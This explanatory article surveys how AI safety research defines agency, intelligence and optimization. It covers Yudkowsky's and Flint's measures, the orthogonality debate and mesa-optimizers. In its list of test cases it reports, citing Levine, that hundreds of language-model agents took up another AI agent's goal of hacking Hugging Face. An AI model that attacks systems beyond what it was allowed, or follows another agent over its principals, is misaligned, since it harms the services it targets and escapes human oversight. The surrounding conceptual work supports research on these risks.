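# Defining agency, intelligence and optimization for AI safety

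## What do the three words mean, and why does AI safety need them defined?

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many of its arguments are about systems that nobody has built yet, so they have to use general words instead of the details of a particular machine. Agency, intelligence and optimization are three such words that appear almost everywhere. They come from ordinary speech and from older disciplines such as economics, biology and psychology, and researchers still disagree about what each one means.

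Optimization is pushing the world towards some outcomes rather than others. An engineer who makes a wing lighter is optimizing, and so is natural selection, which over many generations leaves organisms better at reproducing. Intelligence is being good at optimization, or at learning to do it, across many tasks. Agency is acting on goals of one's own, though it is hard to say when a goal belongs to the thing that pursues it and when it belongs to whoever built the thing.

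More careful definitions are easy to find. According to *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, the AI researcher Shane Legg collected 71 for intelligence alone: 18 from dictionaries, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The best known of them, by Legg and Marcus Hutter, is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It uses "agent" to define "intelligence", so anyone who adopts it also needs to define agency.

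The three words overlap, but one can apply where another doesn't. Evolution produced the eye without foreseeing or wanting anything, so it is an optimizer but not obviously an agent. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, solves a problem that defeated biologists for decades. Yet the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that people don't usually call it an agent, because it takes no actions beyond making predictions. The larva of a sponge, by contrast, has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it a small degree of agency. They divide agency into seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning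 and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They also think that agency and intelligence developed together, because a creature that acts can learn from the difference between what it expected and what it got.

### An argument that turns on the word "intelligent"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard case for worrying about AI to two premises and a conclusion:

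- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis.)
- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning one that could end the human species.

The inference works only if "intelligence" means the same thing throughout, and Müller and Cannon argue that it doesn't. When Bostrom explains superintelligence, he means general intelligence and describes an intellect that far outdoes people in nearly every domain of interest. When he explains orthogonality, he means instrumental intelligence, the narrower capacity to find means to a given end. Each premise looks true under its own meaning of "intelligence", but the conclusion doesn't follow when the meanings differ.

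Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. Orthogonality then starts to look doubtful, because ethics is a domain of interest, so a superintelligent system would be better than people at working out which goals are worth having, and people do sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Game-playing programs already have a superhuman amount of it within their games, but they threaten nobody because their calculations include nothing outside the game. A dangerous chess program would have to work out that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon reply that a system capable of that reasoning should also be able to consider whether winning at chess matters. They call it arbitrary to allow the first kind of reasoning but not the second, and conclude that the argument is unsound, though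 they grant that powerful instrumental AI could still do very significant damage.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He uses the standard example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Until the machine changes its goal, it can judge other goals only by how many paperclips they would produce, and it will usually get more by keeping the goal it has. It can consider the claim that killing everyone is bad, but if "bad" means "fewer paperclips", it has no reason to accept the claim. Häggström allows for exceptions (a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip in reach unless the machine changes its goal), and he concedes that the argument leaves some questions open if some moral claims are objectively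 true.

Häggström seems to be right that the line isn't arbitrary, since noticing the off switch helps the program win, while questioning whether to win mostly doesn't. But his reply assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it, Häggström answered that the goal of such a machine was never simply to maximize paperclips. This answer makes the goal stable by definition, and it leaves open whether the systems that companies build have final goals of that kind. Häggström thinks it debatable whether humans have them. The dispute about the meaning of "intelligent" therefore depends on the meaning of "agent".

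*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) shows this dependence. The first step of the case it outlines is that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed". One can accept this in the weak sense, that the system reliably gets things done, but reject it in the strong sense that Häggström's reply depends on, that the system judges everything by one lasting objective.

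Programmers have a more practical use for definitions. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan would like a definition that lets people inspect a program and tell whether it is optimizing before they run it. Filan imagines someone who uses training to select a neural network that earns high reward, unaware that the network has itself begun to optimize for something else that had correlated with reward until then. Once in use, such a network might cause unwelcome outcomes in the world.

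People have also long objected that software can't have goals and that the goal is always the operator's. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) accepts this for calculators and compilers but finds it less and less adequate for AI systems that act on their own. He would prefer to answer it by defining "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure how much of either a system has, including none.

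### Policies, utility functions and bits

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for what a system does given what it has observed. A thermostat's policy is to heat if the reading is below 20 degrees and otherwise not to. Levine writes a policy as $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of taking action $a$ after the history $h$ of everything the system has observed and done so far. Even a stone has a policy, which is to do nothing whatever happens.

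A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are more preferred. For a chess player it might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The numbers are useful when outcomes are uncertain. A risky move that leads to a win 40% of the time, a draw 40% and a loss 20% has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 of a guaranteed draw. The scale is arbitrary, so 3, 2 and 1 would lead to the same choices. A classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine restates, shows that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency axioms behaves as if maximizing the expected value of such a function. The theorem does not establish whether any list of utilities exists inside the chooser.

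In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, measures optimization in bits. His method needs a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a way to measure what share of them any group makes up (for a finite set, counting works). If a random outcome would be at least as good as the one reached with probability $p$, the result counts as $-\log_2 p$ bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. For example, if eight of a safe's 1,024 settings open it, a random setting works with probability 8/1,024, or 1/128, so opening the safe counts as 7 bits of optimization power. A one-in-a-million result counts as about 19.9 bits.

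The figure depends only on the result, so a burglar who guesses luckily gets the same 7 bits as one who listens to the tumblers. This is part of the reason optimization power alone isn't intelligence. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed dividing it by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into making the system. Evolution, for example, has achieved a great deal, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of deaths.

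### Formal or informal, functional or structural

Definitions of these words can differ in two independent ways, which people often confuse. A definition can be formal, meaning it is stated in mathematics so that calculation can in principle decide a case, or informal, relying on words and judgement. It can also be functional, describing what a thing does regardless of how it works inside, or structural, specifying what parts or computations the thing must contain.

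Definitions can be formal or informal, and functional or structural, and every combination occurs. Optimization power in bits is formal and functional. Legg and Hutter's sentence about achieving goals is functional and, as it stands, informal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition, which *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* quotes, is structural and informal. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A formal structural definition might require that a program contain a table of probabilities and a table of utilities, and that it compute from them the policy with the highest expected utility. The same mathematics gives a functional definition if the program only has to behave as if it had the tables.

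An example in *Draft*, an introduction to optimization, shows why function and structure need separate treatment. Probes land on a cratered planet and roll down to near the bottom of the craters. Later, a rocket carries samples from the planet back to Earth. Both the probes and the rocket end up in a small part of the area they could have reached. The probes would have done so with almost anything inside them, but the rocket needs sensors, computers and working controls even to take off. A purely functional definition may well group the two together. A structural one separates them easily, but it may also exclude things that get the same results by unfamiliar means.

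Some accounts are partly functional and partly structural. Chai and Railton call their seven capacities a "functional kind", but they also want the capacities to occur and work together in a system's architecture. Filan asks for a definition that one can check against source code. He cares that the definition is structural, and thinks mathematics would help only if it made the checking easier.

### Seven test cases

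One way to compare definitions is to try them on the same examples. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a page on a personal wiki, lists more than a dozen rival tests, such as whether a thing searches through possible answers, hits a small target in a large space, or keeps working when its surroundings change. It also lists example cases, and four of the seven cases below appear there in some form.

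- A thermostat switches a heater on and off to hold a room near a chosen temperature. It senses and acts, and it copes with an open window. But if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead, Levine notes, it will go on calling for more as the room gets colder.
- A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and a push only delays it. Nothing in the ball represents the bottom.
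- A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would. If an optimizer is whatever makes some quantity much higher than it would otherwise be, the cap is an optimizer of water in the bottle. Filan regards this as a counterexample to the definition, since the cap is just a rigid object that someone else designed for a purpose.
- A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and many trees will sprout again from a stump. No part of it steers while the rest is steered.
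- A chess engine looks many moves ahead, scores the positions it finds and picks a move. The search is there in the code for anyone to read. Its whole world is a board of 64 squares.
- A company pursues profit and can outlast every one of its employees, who are agents themselves and may want other things. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group can have agency in its own right. In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, large institutions such as finance and the courts appear more as a container in which agents interact.
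- A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, with tools that let it browse the web, run code and carry out long projects. By Levine's account, hundreds of such agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The goal came from another AI agent and from no human.

A good definition should at least get easy cases right, such as counting a chess engine as an optimizer and excluding a bottle cap. Filan points out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that a definition which wrongly includes the bottle cap can also exclude real optimizers. For example, a chess engine with an equally strong backup makes no difference to the result, because the backup would have won anyway, but it is still optimizing.

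For the thermostat, the ball and the tree, a degree and a reason for it are more useful than a yes or no. A definition can count the ball as an optimizer and still be acceptable, provided that it counts the ball as a very weak one. Levine describes a scale from the thermostat through the chess engine to a human being, who chooses goals and revises them over decades, and asks what exactly increases along it. A definition of agency should provide an answer. For the company, it should settle whether the verdict applies to the whole or only to the members. The language-model agent differs from these cases because intuitions about it conflict and a good deal depends on who is right. Here a definition should lead to a conclusion that people didn't already believe and that they can check.

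No current definition clearly does all of this, and two disagreements underlie most of the attempts. The first is whether a definition should be formal or functional. A definition can be both, as optimization power shows, but in practice people have to choose between a formula that settles cases by calculation and a looser description of what a thing does, which may cover more of the cases they care about. The second disagreement is over what the definitions are for. Agency, intelligence and optimization may be worth studying for their own sake, as features of the world with their own laws, or they may matter mainly as ways of looking at processes that shape the future, to be used only where they help.

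## What makes a process an optimization process?

Two functional definitions dominate the discussion. Yudkowsky's, from 2008, depends on how improbable a result is. Alex Flint's, from 2020, depends on whether a whole physical system keeps heading for the same few states when someone disturbs it. Both rule out colliding billiard balls, but for different reasons. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky notes that nobody can normally predict where the balls will stop without working through every collision, whereas anyone who plays chess against the computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win without predicting its moves. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint notes that if you move one ball a few inches while the others are rolling, they will probably all come to rest somewhere else. The two definitions give different answers for some simpler systems, such as a single ball in a valley.

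### Counting outcomes

Yudkowsky's optimization power is $-\log_2$ of the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The simplest way to find that share is to count outcomes, but the count depends on how finely they are described. If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the fourth best, the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the result counts as 8 bits. Suppose a more detailed description splits each of the four best outcomes into 64 distinguishable states (perhaps the same house with the furniture in 64 arrangements) and leaves the other 1,020 as they were. Then 256 of the 1,276 outcomes are at least as good as the one reached, and the figure drops to about 2.3 bits, even though the process has not changed.

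Splitting every outcome into 64 would have left the figure at 8, so the problem is uneven splitting, but nothing in nature determines what counts as an even split. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore allows outcomes to be weighted instead of counted. If the four best outcomes have a combined weight of 4/1,024, dividing them more finely doesn't change that total. The weights are meant to be the probabilities that the outcomes would have had without optimization. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), make such a default distribution part of the definition and interpret it as what would happen if nobody acted or if someone took a default action.

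It is not obvious where the default distribution comes from. Suppose a friend who knows the city drives you to the airport. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. You could measure your friend's optimization power against random turns at each junction, but that default doesn't match your beliefs, because you expect to reach the airport by any route your friend might take. *Meaning and Agency*, in a passage that a reader quoted in reply to *Optimisation Measures* (2023), concludes that you have to forget about the agent while remembering everything else, which you can only do if you already know where the agent is. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a related worry about tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The default distribution has to include facts like these, and working them out is most of what the measure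 was meant to do.

### When does it help to talk about optimization?

Yudkowsky also requires that knowing what a mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the whole message needed to describe events. This rules out crediting a sequence of 30 coin flips to a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a billion, so the mind would be credited with 30 bits of optimization, but stating what it wanted takes as many bits as listing the flips. There must also be no better description that leaves optimization out. For a coin that always lands heads, "always heads" is enough, and adding that the coin wants to land heads only makes the message longer. Yudkowsky uses this condition to decide when to take the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

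The condition also lets Yudkowsky handle cases where nobody knows what a process prefers. An observer uses some of the evidence to infer the preferences and some to infer the power, and then predicts the rest. The improvement in prediction must outweigh the added complexity of the hypothesis. A reader of *Optimization* objected that, without a narrow range of possible preferences, any behaviour might count as optimizing something. Yudkowsky replied that most things we usefully call optimizers keep their preferences for much longer than the interval between observations, so later behaviour can test a guess made from earlier behaviour. Some processes have no stable preferences to find. If gene variant A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a population can cycle through them indefinitely, with no preference ordering to measure it against.

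A drawback of this definition is that whether something counts as an optimizer depends on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky accepts this, and adds that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being as a set of moving parts. Filan rejects it because someone with a program's source code can calculate what the program will do. Under this definition, they would have to conclude that the program isn't optimizing, even though this is the situation in which they most need to know whether it is.

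A high score, which is meant to be evidence of an optimizer, can also be evidence against one, as a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out. Suppose that any optimizer in the area would reliably achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result then suggests that there was no optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. Judging whether an optimizer was present requires comparing the probability of the actual result with an optimizer to its probability without one, and optimization power gives at most one of these probabilities.

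Other readers complained about how the measure handles wealth and effort. A rich person can reach outcomes that would otherwise be very improbable, and you can't tell from the bits whether money or skill was responsible. One reader of *Optimization* thought he could build some sort of motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but only a litter for carrying people on a desert island. Yudkowsky answered that this was partly why he spoke of optimization *processes*, since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of builders. That seems right, but it means the bits measure the whole arrangement and can't easily be assigned to one person in it.

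A score in bits doesn't directly measure effort. Suppose one safe has 1,024 settings and another has 1,048,576, and each opens with only one setting, which is written on its door. Opening the first counts as 10 bits and opening the second as 20, though both are easy. The opposite mistake is to rate exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, as the best method because it always finds the best answer eventually. A reply in *Can you make sense of Shane Legg’s objection, then?* points out that exhaustive search wins only if there is unlimited time. An AI that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something would score zero with it. Another comment, under *How to measure optimisation power*, claims more generally that the measure already includes resource use implicitly. It does when resource use affects the result. But if two programs both open the safe before the deadline,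 they get the same score even if one uses a thousand times as much electricity.

### Attempts to repair the measure

Ranking outcomes also ignores how much better one is than another. Reaching the second-best of three outcomes seems a bigger achievement when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst, but it gets the same number of bits in both cases. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculating what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached.

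This measure is flawed because an outcome that can't happen can change the score. If two equally likely outcomes are worth 0 and 1, the worse one contributes nothing to the total, so the whole total comes from the better one, and reaching the better one scores 0 bits. If we add a third outcome worth minus a million that has no chance of happening, the same result scores almost exactly 1 bit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that an impossible disaster can make the score as low as you like, but by their formula it moves the score towards Yudkowsky's original figure.

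They also examine John Wentworth's idea of translating utilities into codes. Each outcome with utility $u$ is assigned a probability proportional to $2^u$. The most efficient code for those probabilities gives better outcomes shorter descriptions, with each extra unit of utility saving one bit. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing expected message length. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so doubling all the utilities gives twice as many bits for the same achievement.

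In the sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, they set out what they wanted from a score that depends on the default distribution $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that an action brings about, and the utility function $u$:

- Small changes to the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same number to all the utilities makes no difference.
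- The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- A lottery between two actions scores the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

They also had an informal requirement that the measure be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it shouldn't just repeat expected utility.

Unfortunately it more or less has to. They proved that a score meets all six formal conditions exactly when it is the gain in expected utility divided by some scale factor:

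$$\text{OP}(p, p_a, u) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_p[u]}{s(p,u)}$$

Here $s$ is positive and continuous, and multiplying the utilities by a positive constant multiplies $s$ by the same constant. The proof starts from the lottery condition, which makes the score an average of scores for single outcomes. Because higher expected utility always means a higher score, these single scores rank every gamble in the same order as $u$ does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they can therefore differ from $u$ only in scale and zero point. The condition about unchanged expected utility fixes the zero point, which leaves only the scale to choose. A clever choice of scale might still produce something interesting, so the result isn't strictly an impossibility theorem. The paper calls it moderately strong evidence that no measure will satisfy all seven requirements.

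Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six. They illustrate one failure with three equally likely outcomes that have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always gets 3 has an expected utility of 3 and scores about 0.58 bits. An action that gets 0 half the time and 4 half the time has an expected utility of 2 but scores about 0.79 bits. This is a fault only if the measure should reflect the utilities of outcomes as well as their order, and Yudkowsky defined it using only their order.

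In 2012, Alex Altair suggested dividing the gain in expected utility by the initial expected utility. Going from 1 to 2 then scores 1, but if you add 9 to every utility, the same improvement goes from 10 to 11 and scores 0.1. Scott Garrabrant's proposal is more promising, and gives up the lottery condition. It scores an action by the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would have done at least as well, so effort that made no difference to the result scores zero. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, given here in bits. By their formula, raising the chance of the better of two outcomes from 50% to 90% scores about 0.7 bits, raising it to 99% scores about 2.3 bits, and making it certain scores infinity. They call the proposal "not obviously weird",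 though an infinite score seems fairly weird when there are only two outcomes.

They also list reasons the project might be a mistake. Expected utility might already be the right measure, or Altair may be right that optimization is about orderings and has nothing to do with utilities. The search might also need a practical use to guide it, and they don't have one.

### Flint's optimizing systems

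Flint defines an optimizing system by how it behaves on the way to a result. It tends to move from a broad basin of attraction towards a small set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. His example is a group of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, materials and a blueprint. If someone comes in at night, moves the bricks and takes down a wall, the builders repair the damage the next day and still build the house. Flint calls the builders and the bricks together an optimizing system.

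Such systems vary in three respects. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone scrambles the critical parts of its computer's memory. *Duality* is how far one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it works on. It's high for a robot that moves a vase and nonexistent for a tree. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give the system a new target and leave it just as effective. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot put the vase somewhere else. No tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley. A tree would grow leaves of another shape only if someone altered the DNA in all its cells at once.

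In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Krakovna and Kumar tried to define two of these ideas precisely in a much simpler world. The Game of Life is an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule determines every cell's next state from its neighbours. The agent is a pattern $p$ of live cells, and its surroundings are a context $c$. The pattern is robust for a set of target states $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if, for every $c$ in $C$, placing $p$ in $c$ produces a grid that eventually reaches a state in $P$. The basin of attraction is the largest $C$ for which this holds.

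An "eater" is a pattern that destroys gliders, which are small travelling patterns, when they run into it. Many different starting grids end with only the eater on the board, much as a ball ends up at the bottom of its valley. A pattern that acts as a general computer is highly retargetable, because a new input gives it a new output, but a stray glider that hits the input will also change the output. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict for this reason. They did not manage to define what makes a target "small" or a basin "large". They also withdrew one of their examples, the empty board, after realising that stray cells die out around any finite pattern, so every pattern would have passed the same test.

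### The square root of two

Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which means stepping repeatedly down the slope of a function until it reaches a low point. The function is $(x^2-2)^2$, which is lowest where $x^2 = 2$. Its slope is $4x(x^2-2)$ and the step size is 0.001, so each step replaces the estimate $x$ with

$$x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2-2)$$

At the starting estimate of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. After roughly 1,300 steps, the slope is almost zero and the program stops with an estimate within a billionth of √2.

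If you overwrite the estimate while the program is running, it carries on from the new number and still finds the answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result. Flint says that any number the computer can represent will do, but this isn't true:

- 3 does no harm. The next estimate is 2.916, and the following ones go down to √2.
- −1 leads to −1.004 and then to −√2, which is just as low a point of the function but a different number.
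- 0 stops the program at once, because the slope there is zero. It gives 0 as its answer.
- 100 leads to about −3,899, then to about 237 million, and a few steps later to numbers too large for the computer.

Each step multiplies the estimate $x$ by $1.008 - 0.004x^2$. If the starting estimate is between 0 and about 15.9, this factor is positive and the estimate settles on √2, unless it starts so near 0 that the program stops immediately. Between about 15.9 and 22.4, the estimate jumps across zero at least once and can end up at either root. Beyond about 22.4, the factor is below −1, so the estimate swings further out with each step. Halving the step size would raise this last threshold to about 31.7.

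Flint's definition still holds, since he says that every basin has an edge and that a system that crosses it dies. But knowing what a program is for evidently doesn't tell you how much disturbance it can take, since Flint himself got this wrong for a loop of a few lines.

### Attractors and their edges

Mathematicians who study dynamical systems, meaning anything whose state changes by a fixed rule, already have words for most of this. An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from everywhere nearby, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead there. Flint says that his concept is very close to that of a system with attractors. (He confuses matters slightly by using a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor that the system goes round forever. Earlier he had said that a satellite stays in its new orbit after a push, and so isn't an optimizing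 system. The earlier statement is the right one.)

Under these definitions, a push that changes only a system's state just gives it another starting point. If that point is in the basin, the system will recover by definition, so the words "despite disturbances" add little for pushes of this kind. Changing the system's rule, for example by turning the ball into a cube, is different. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) defines robustness as the ability to withstand changes in a system's parameters and resilience as the ability to reject noise. Flint's "robustness" covers both, so two people who call a system robust may mean different things.

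Researchers can look for the edge of a basin by experiment. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) does this for creatures in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. The experimenters applied targeted disturbances at different locations and mapped the lethal zones, where a disturbance pushes the creature out of its basin. They also point out that, in general, a given kind of disturbance may reach only some of the states in a basin. An AI system tested this way can therefore recover from every disturbance in one set of tests and still be easily pushed out of its basin by another kind.

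Calculation cannot always determine which starting points are in a basin, either. *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems* (2023) proves this using a system that simulates a computer program, in which a starting point is in the basin exactly when the program eventually halts. Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can tell whether a program will halt, so no procedure can map this basin. The same is true of every system sufficiently similar to it. Many basins are still easy to map, such as the square-root program's, but even a fully mathematical version of Flint's definition would leave some cases that nobody could decide.

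### A ball, a bottle cap, a liver and a tree

If the ball is equally likely to stop at any of 1,024 places and lower is better, reaching the lowest counts as 10 bits of optimization. But Yudkowsky's condition excludes the ball, because its whole path can be predicted from gravity and friction, and attributing a goal to it makes the prediction no easier. Flint counts it as a weak optimizing system, because it still reaches the bottom after changes to its position and speed, but not after many other changes. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also makes the system fragile in new ways. Flipping one critical bit might disable the robot, and reversing the sign of a calculation might make it carry the ball to the top.

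Filan's bottle cap keeps water where it otherwise wouldn't stay, so the result is improbable by default. But "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more briefly than any goal would, so Yudkowsky's condition excludes it too. Filan accepts this reluctantly, because the condition might also exclude programs that optimize badly in complicated ways that one can predict from their source code. Flint excludes the cap because the starting states and the target states are the same, namely all the water in the bottle, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on, and suggested that it is a real optimizer because it would stay on in a far wider range of circumstances, including hostile ones. This is close to Flint's idea of robustness.

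Filan added the liver example because a liver is too complicated for the "rigid object" reply to work. You couldn't earn money without a functioning liver, so your bank balance is much higher than it would be if your liver were missing or did something random. Yet it seems absurd to say that your liver is optimizing your bank balance. Yudkowsky's condition may handle this case better than Filan allows. Bankers, pensioners and babies have livers that do much the same things, so the theory that livers optimize for money predicts nothing that "it cleans the blood and helps with digestion" doesn't. One reader proposed a causal version of this argument, in which the liver affects income only through health, so it is better thought of as a health optimizer. Flint rejects the question because the optimizing system is the person together with the economy, and asking whether the liver is the optimizer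 within it is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

The two accounts probably agree about the tree. Hardly any arrangement of the same atoms is a full-grown tree, so the tree has an enormous number of bits by any ordering that ranks bigger trees higher. "It will grow to full size, and grow back if you cut it" is also much shorter than a forecast of every cell. For Flint, the tree is an optimizing system more robust than anything people have built, but no separate part of it does the optimizing. Natural selection isn't that part, because it produced the tree but isn't present where the tree is growing. DNA isn't either, because it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and altering it in a few cells would hardly affect the tree.

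### Should we stop talking about optimizers?

Flint concludes from cases like the liver that we should "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only whether a whole system is an optimizing system. This is persuasive for trees but less so for robots, and Flint's own idea of duality depends on there being systems in which one can identify the part that does the optimizing. Somebody who wants to inspect a neural network before running it, as Filan does, also needs to ask about the network by itself, since it isn't yet part of a larger system.

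Retargetability suggests a way to find the optimizer, though Flint only hints at it. On this test, the optimizer is the part where a small change would give the system a new target without making it less effective. In the robot, this is the part of the memory that holds the goal. In a chess engine, it's the function that scores positions, because reversing its sign would make the engine play just as skilfully to lose. Damage to your liver might stop you from earning money, but no small change to it would make you pursue fame instead, whereas a conversation might. The test can wrongly include things outside the optimizer. Holding a warm lamp near a thermostat's sensor makes the room settle at a lower temperature, but the lamp isn't part of the thermostat. Still, the test correctly excludes the liver, and it doesn't require settling whether an optimizer must contain an internal search.

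### Who chooses the target?

Yudkowsky's measure needs an ordering of outcomes, which an observer has to supply or infer. Flint's definition also needs someone to decide what belongs in the target set, although where a system ends up is a fact about the system. For example, overwriting the estimate in the square-root program with −1 leads it to the negative root, which is acceptable only if the target set includes both roots. Sometimes there is no target set. As Flint observes, a person who wants money has no particular bank balance at which to stop. Such a goal provides only an ordering of outcomes, which is what Yudkowsky's measure uses.

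The choice of variables matters even more. A cup of tea cools to room temperature however hot it starts, and it cools again if you add hot water. If you describe it by its temperature, it's as good an optimizing system as the ball. But Flint denies that the universe is optimizing for disorder, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are disordered, so the target set would be almost as big as the basin. By the same argument, neither the tea nor the ball is an optimizing system. Of all the ways to arrange the molecules in a sealed kitchen without changing the total energy, nearly all have the tea at room temperature. Similarly, nearly all the arrangements of a ball and a valley with the same total energy have the ball at the bottom and its energy in the ground as heat. The ball counts as an optimizing system only if you describe it by its position and ignore the slight warming of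 its surroundings.

Yudkowsky explains why people describe things this way. In his example, a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and you don't know how it's set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of disorder from something you care about. By the second law of thermodynamics, that bit has to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat, which you don't care about. If people cared equally about every detail of the universe, the second law would make optimization impossible.

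So the target depends partly on what the observer cares about, but not every choice of target is legitimate. Otherwise an observer could turn any process into an optimizer by waiting until it finished and calling wherever it stopped the target. Yudkowsky's condition and Flint's together make this much harder, because they require that the target be stated briefly and in advance, and that the system still reach it when disturbed in ways it hasn't met before. Thirty coin flips fail this test because the only way to state the target is to list them. Billiard balls fail because a slight nudge stops them from reaching the target. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom after a push, while builders can also cope with a missing wall.

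## Must an optimizer search for its solutions internally?

Yudkowsky's and Flint's definitions don't depend on how a system gets its results. Many AI safety researchers reserve "optimizer" for systems that search internally by generating options, scoring them against a criterion and picking among them. This narrower use excludes trees, which reach full size without considering alternatives. Whether it is better depends on what search adds to a system that already gets results. Researchers can now look inside some neural networks to check for search.

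### Selection and control

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimization" for two things they should distinguish. Selection is trying many candidates and keeping the best. An algorithm that tunes a neural network proposes some settings, gets a score and tries again, and only the final settings matter. Control is acting once, in the world, with feedback along the way. A heat-seeking missile can correct its course, but it flies only one path, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

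A thermostat controls without selecting, because it never compares what would happen with the heater on and with it off. A chess engine is also a controller, because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it selects each move by searching inside the computer. Demski says that the best way we know to make a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

Optimization power is easier to measure for selection, because an observer can inspect the options and their scores. A control system takes only one path, so the observer has to supply a default distribution. A controller that searches internally can also do well by one standard and badly by another. For example, a chess engine with a bug in its castling rules may find the best move in its model of the game and still lose. One of Demski's readers concluded that a system can search internally without optimizing anything outside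 itself. So internal search isn't sufficient to make something one of Flint's optimizing systems, and the thermostat shows that it isn't necessary either.

Some cases are hard to classify as either selection or control. A gambler choosing repeatedly between slot machines always has the same options, as in selection, but pays for every pull, as in control. Natural selection tries out candidates, but these are organisms that live and die in the world. Demski says he is "somewhat confused" about the distinction, and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

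### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines optimizers by their structure and requires selection. To qualify, a system must search internally and have an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition includes the chess engine but excludes bottle caps, plants and most image classifiers. It also excludes thermostats, even though the dial explicitly represents a target, and missiles that steer by formula, even if they have a model of where their target is going.

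*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes what training has optimized a network to do from what the network itself optimizes for, if anything. It calls the training process the base optimizer, and it calls a trained network that does its own search a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". Behaviour alone is a poor guide to a network's objective because one can invent an objective to fit any behaviour. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximizes a function that equals 1 when the cap behaves like a bottle cap and 0 otherwise.

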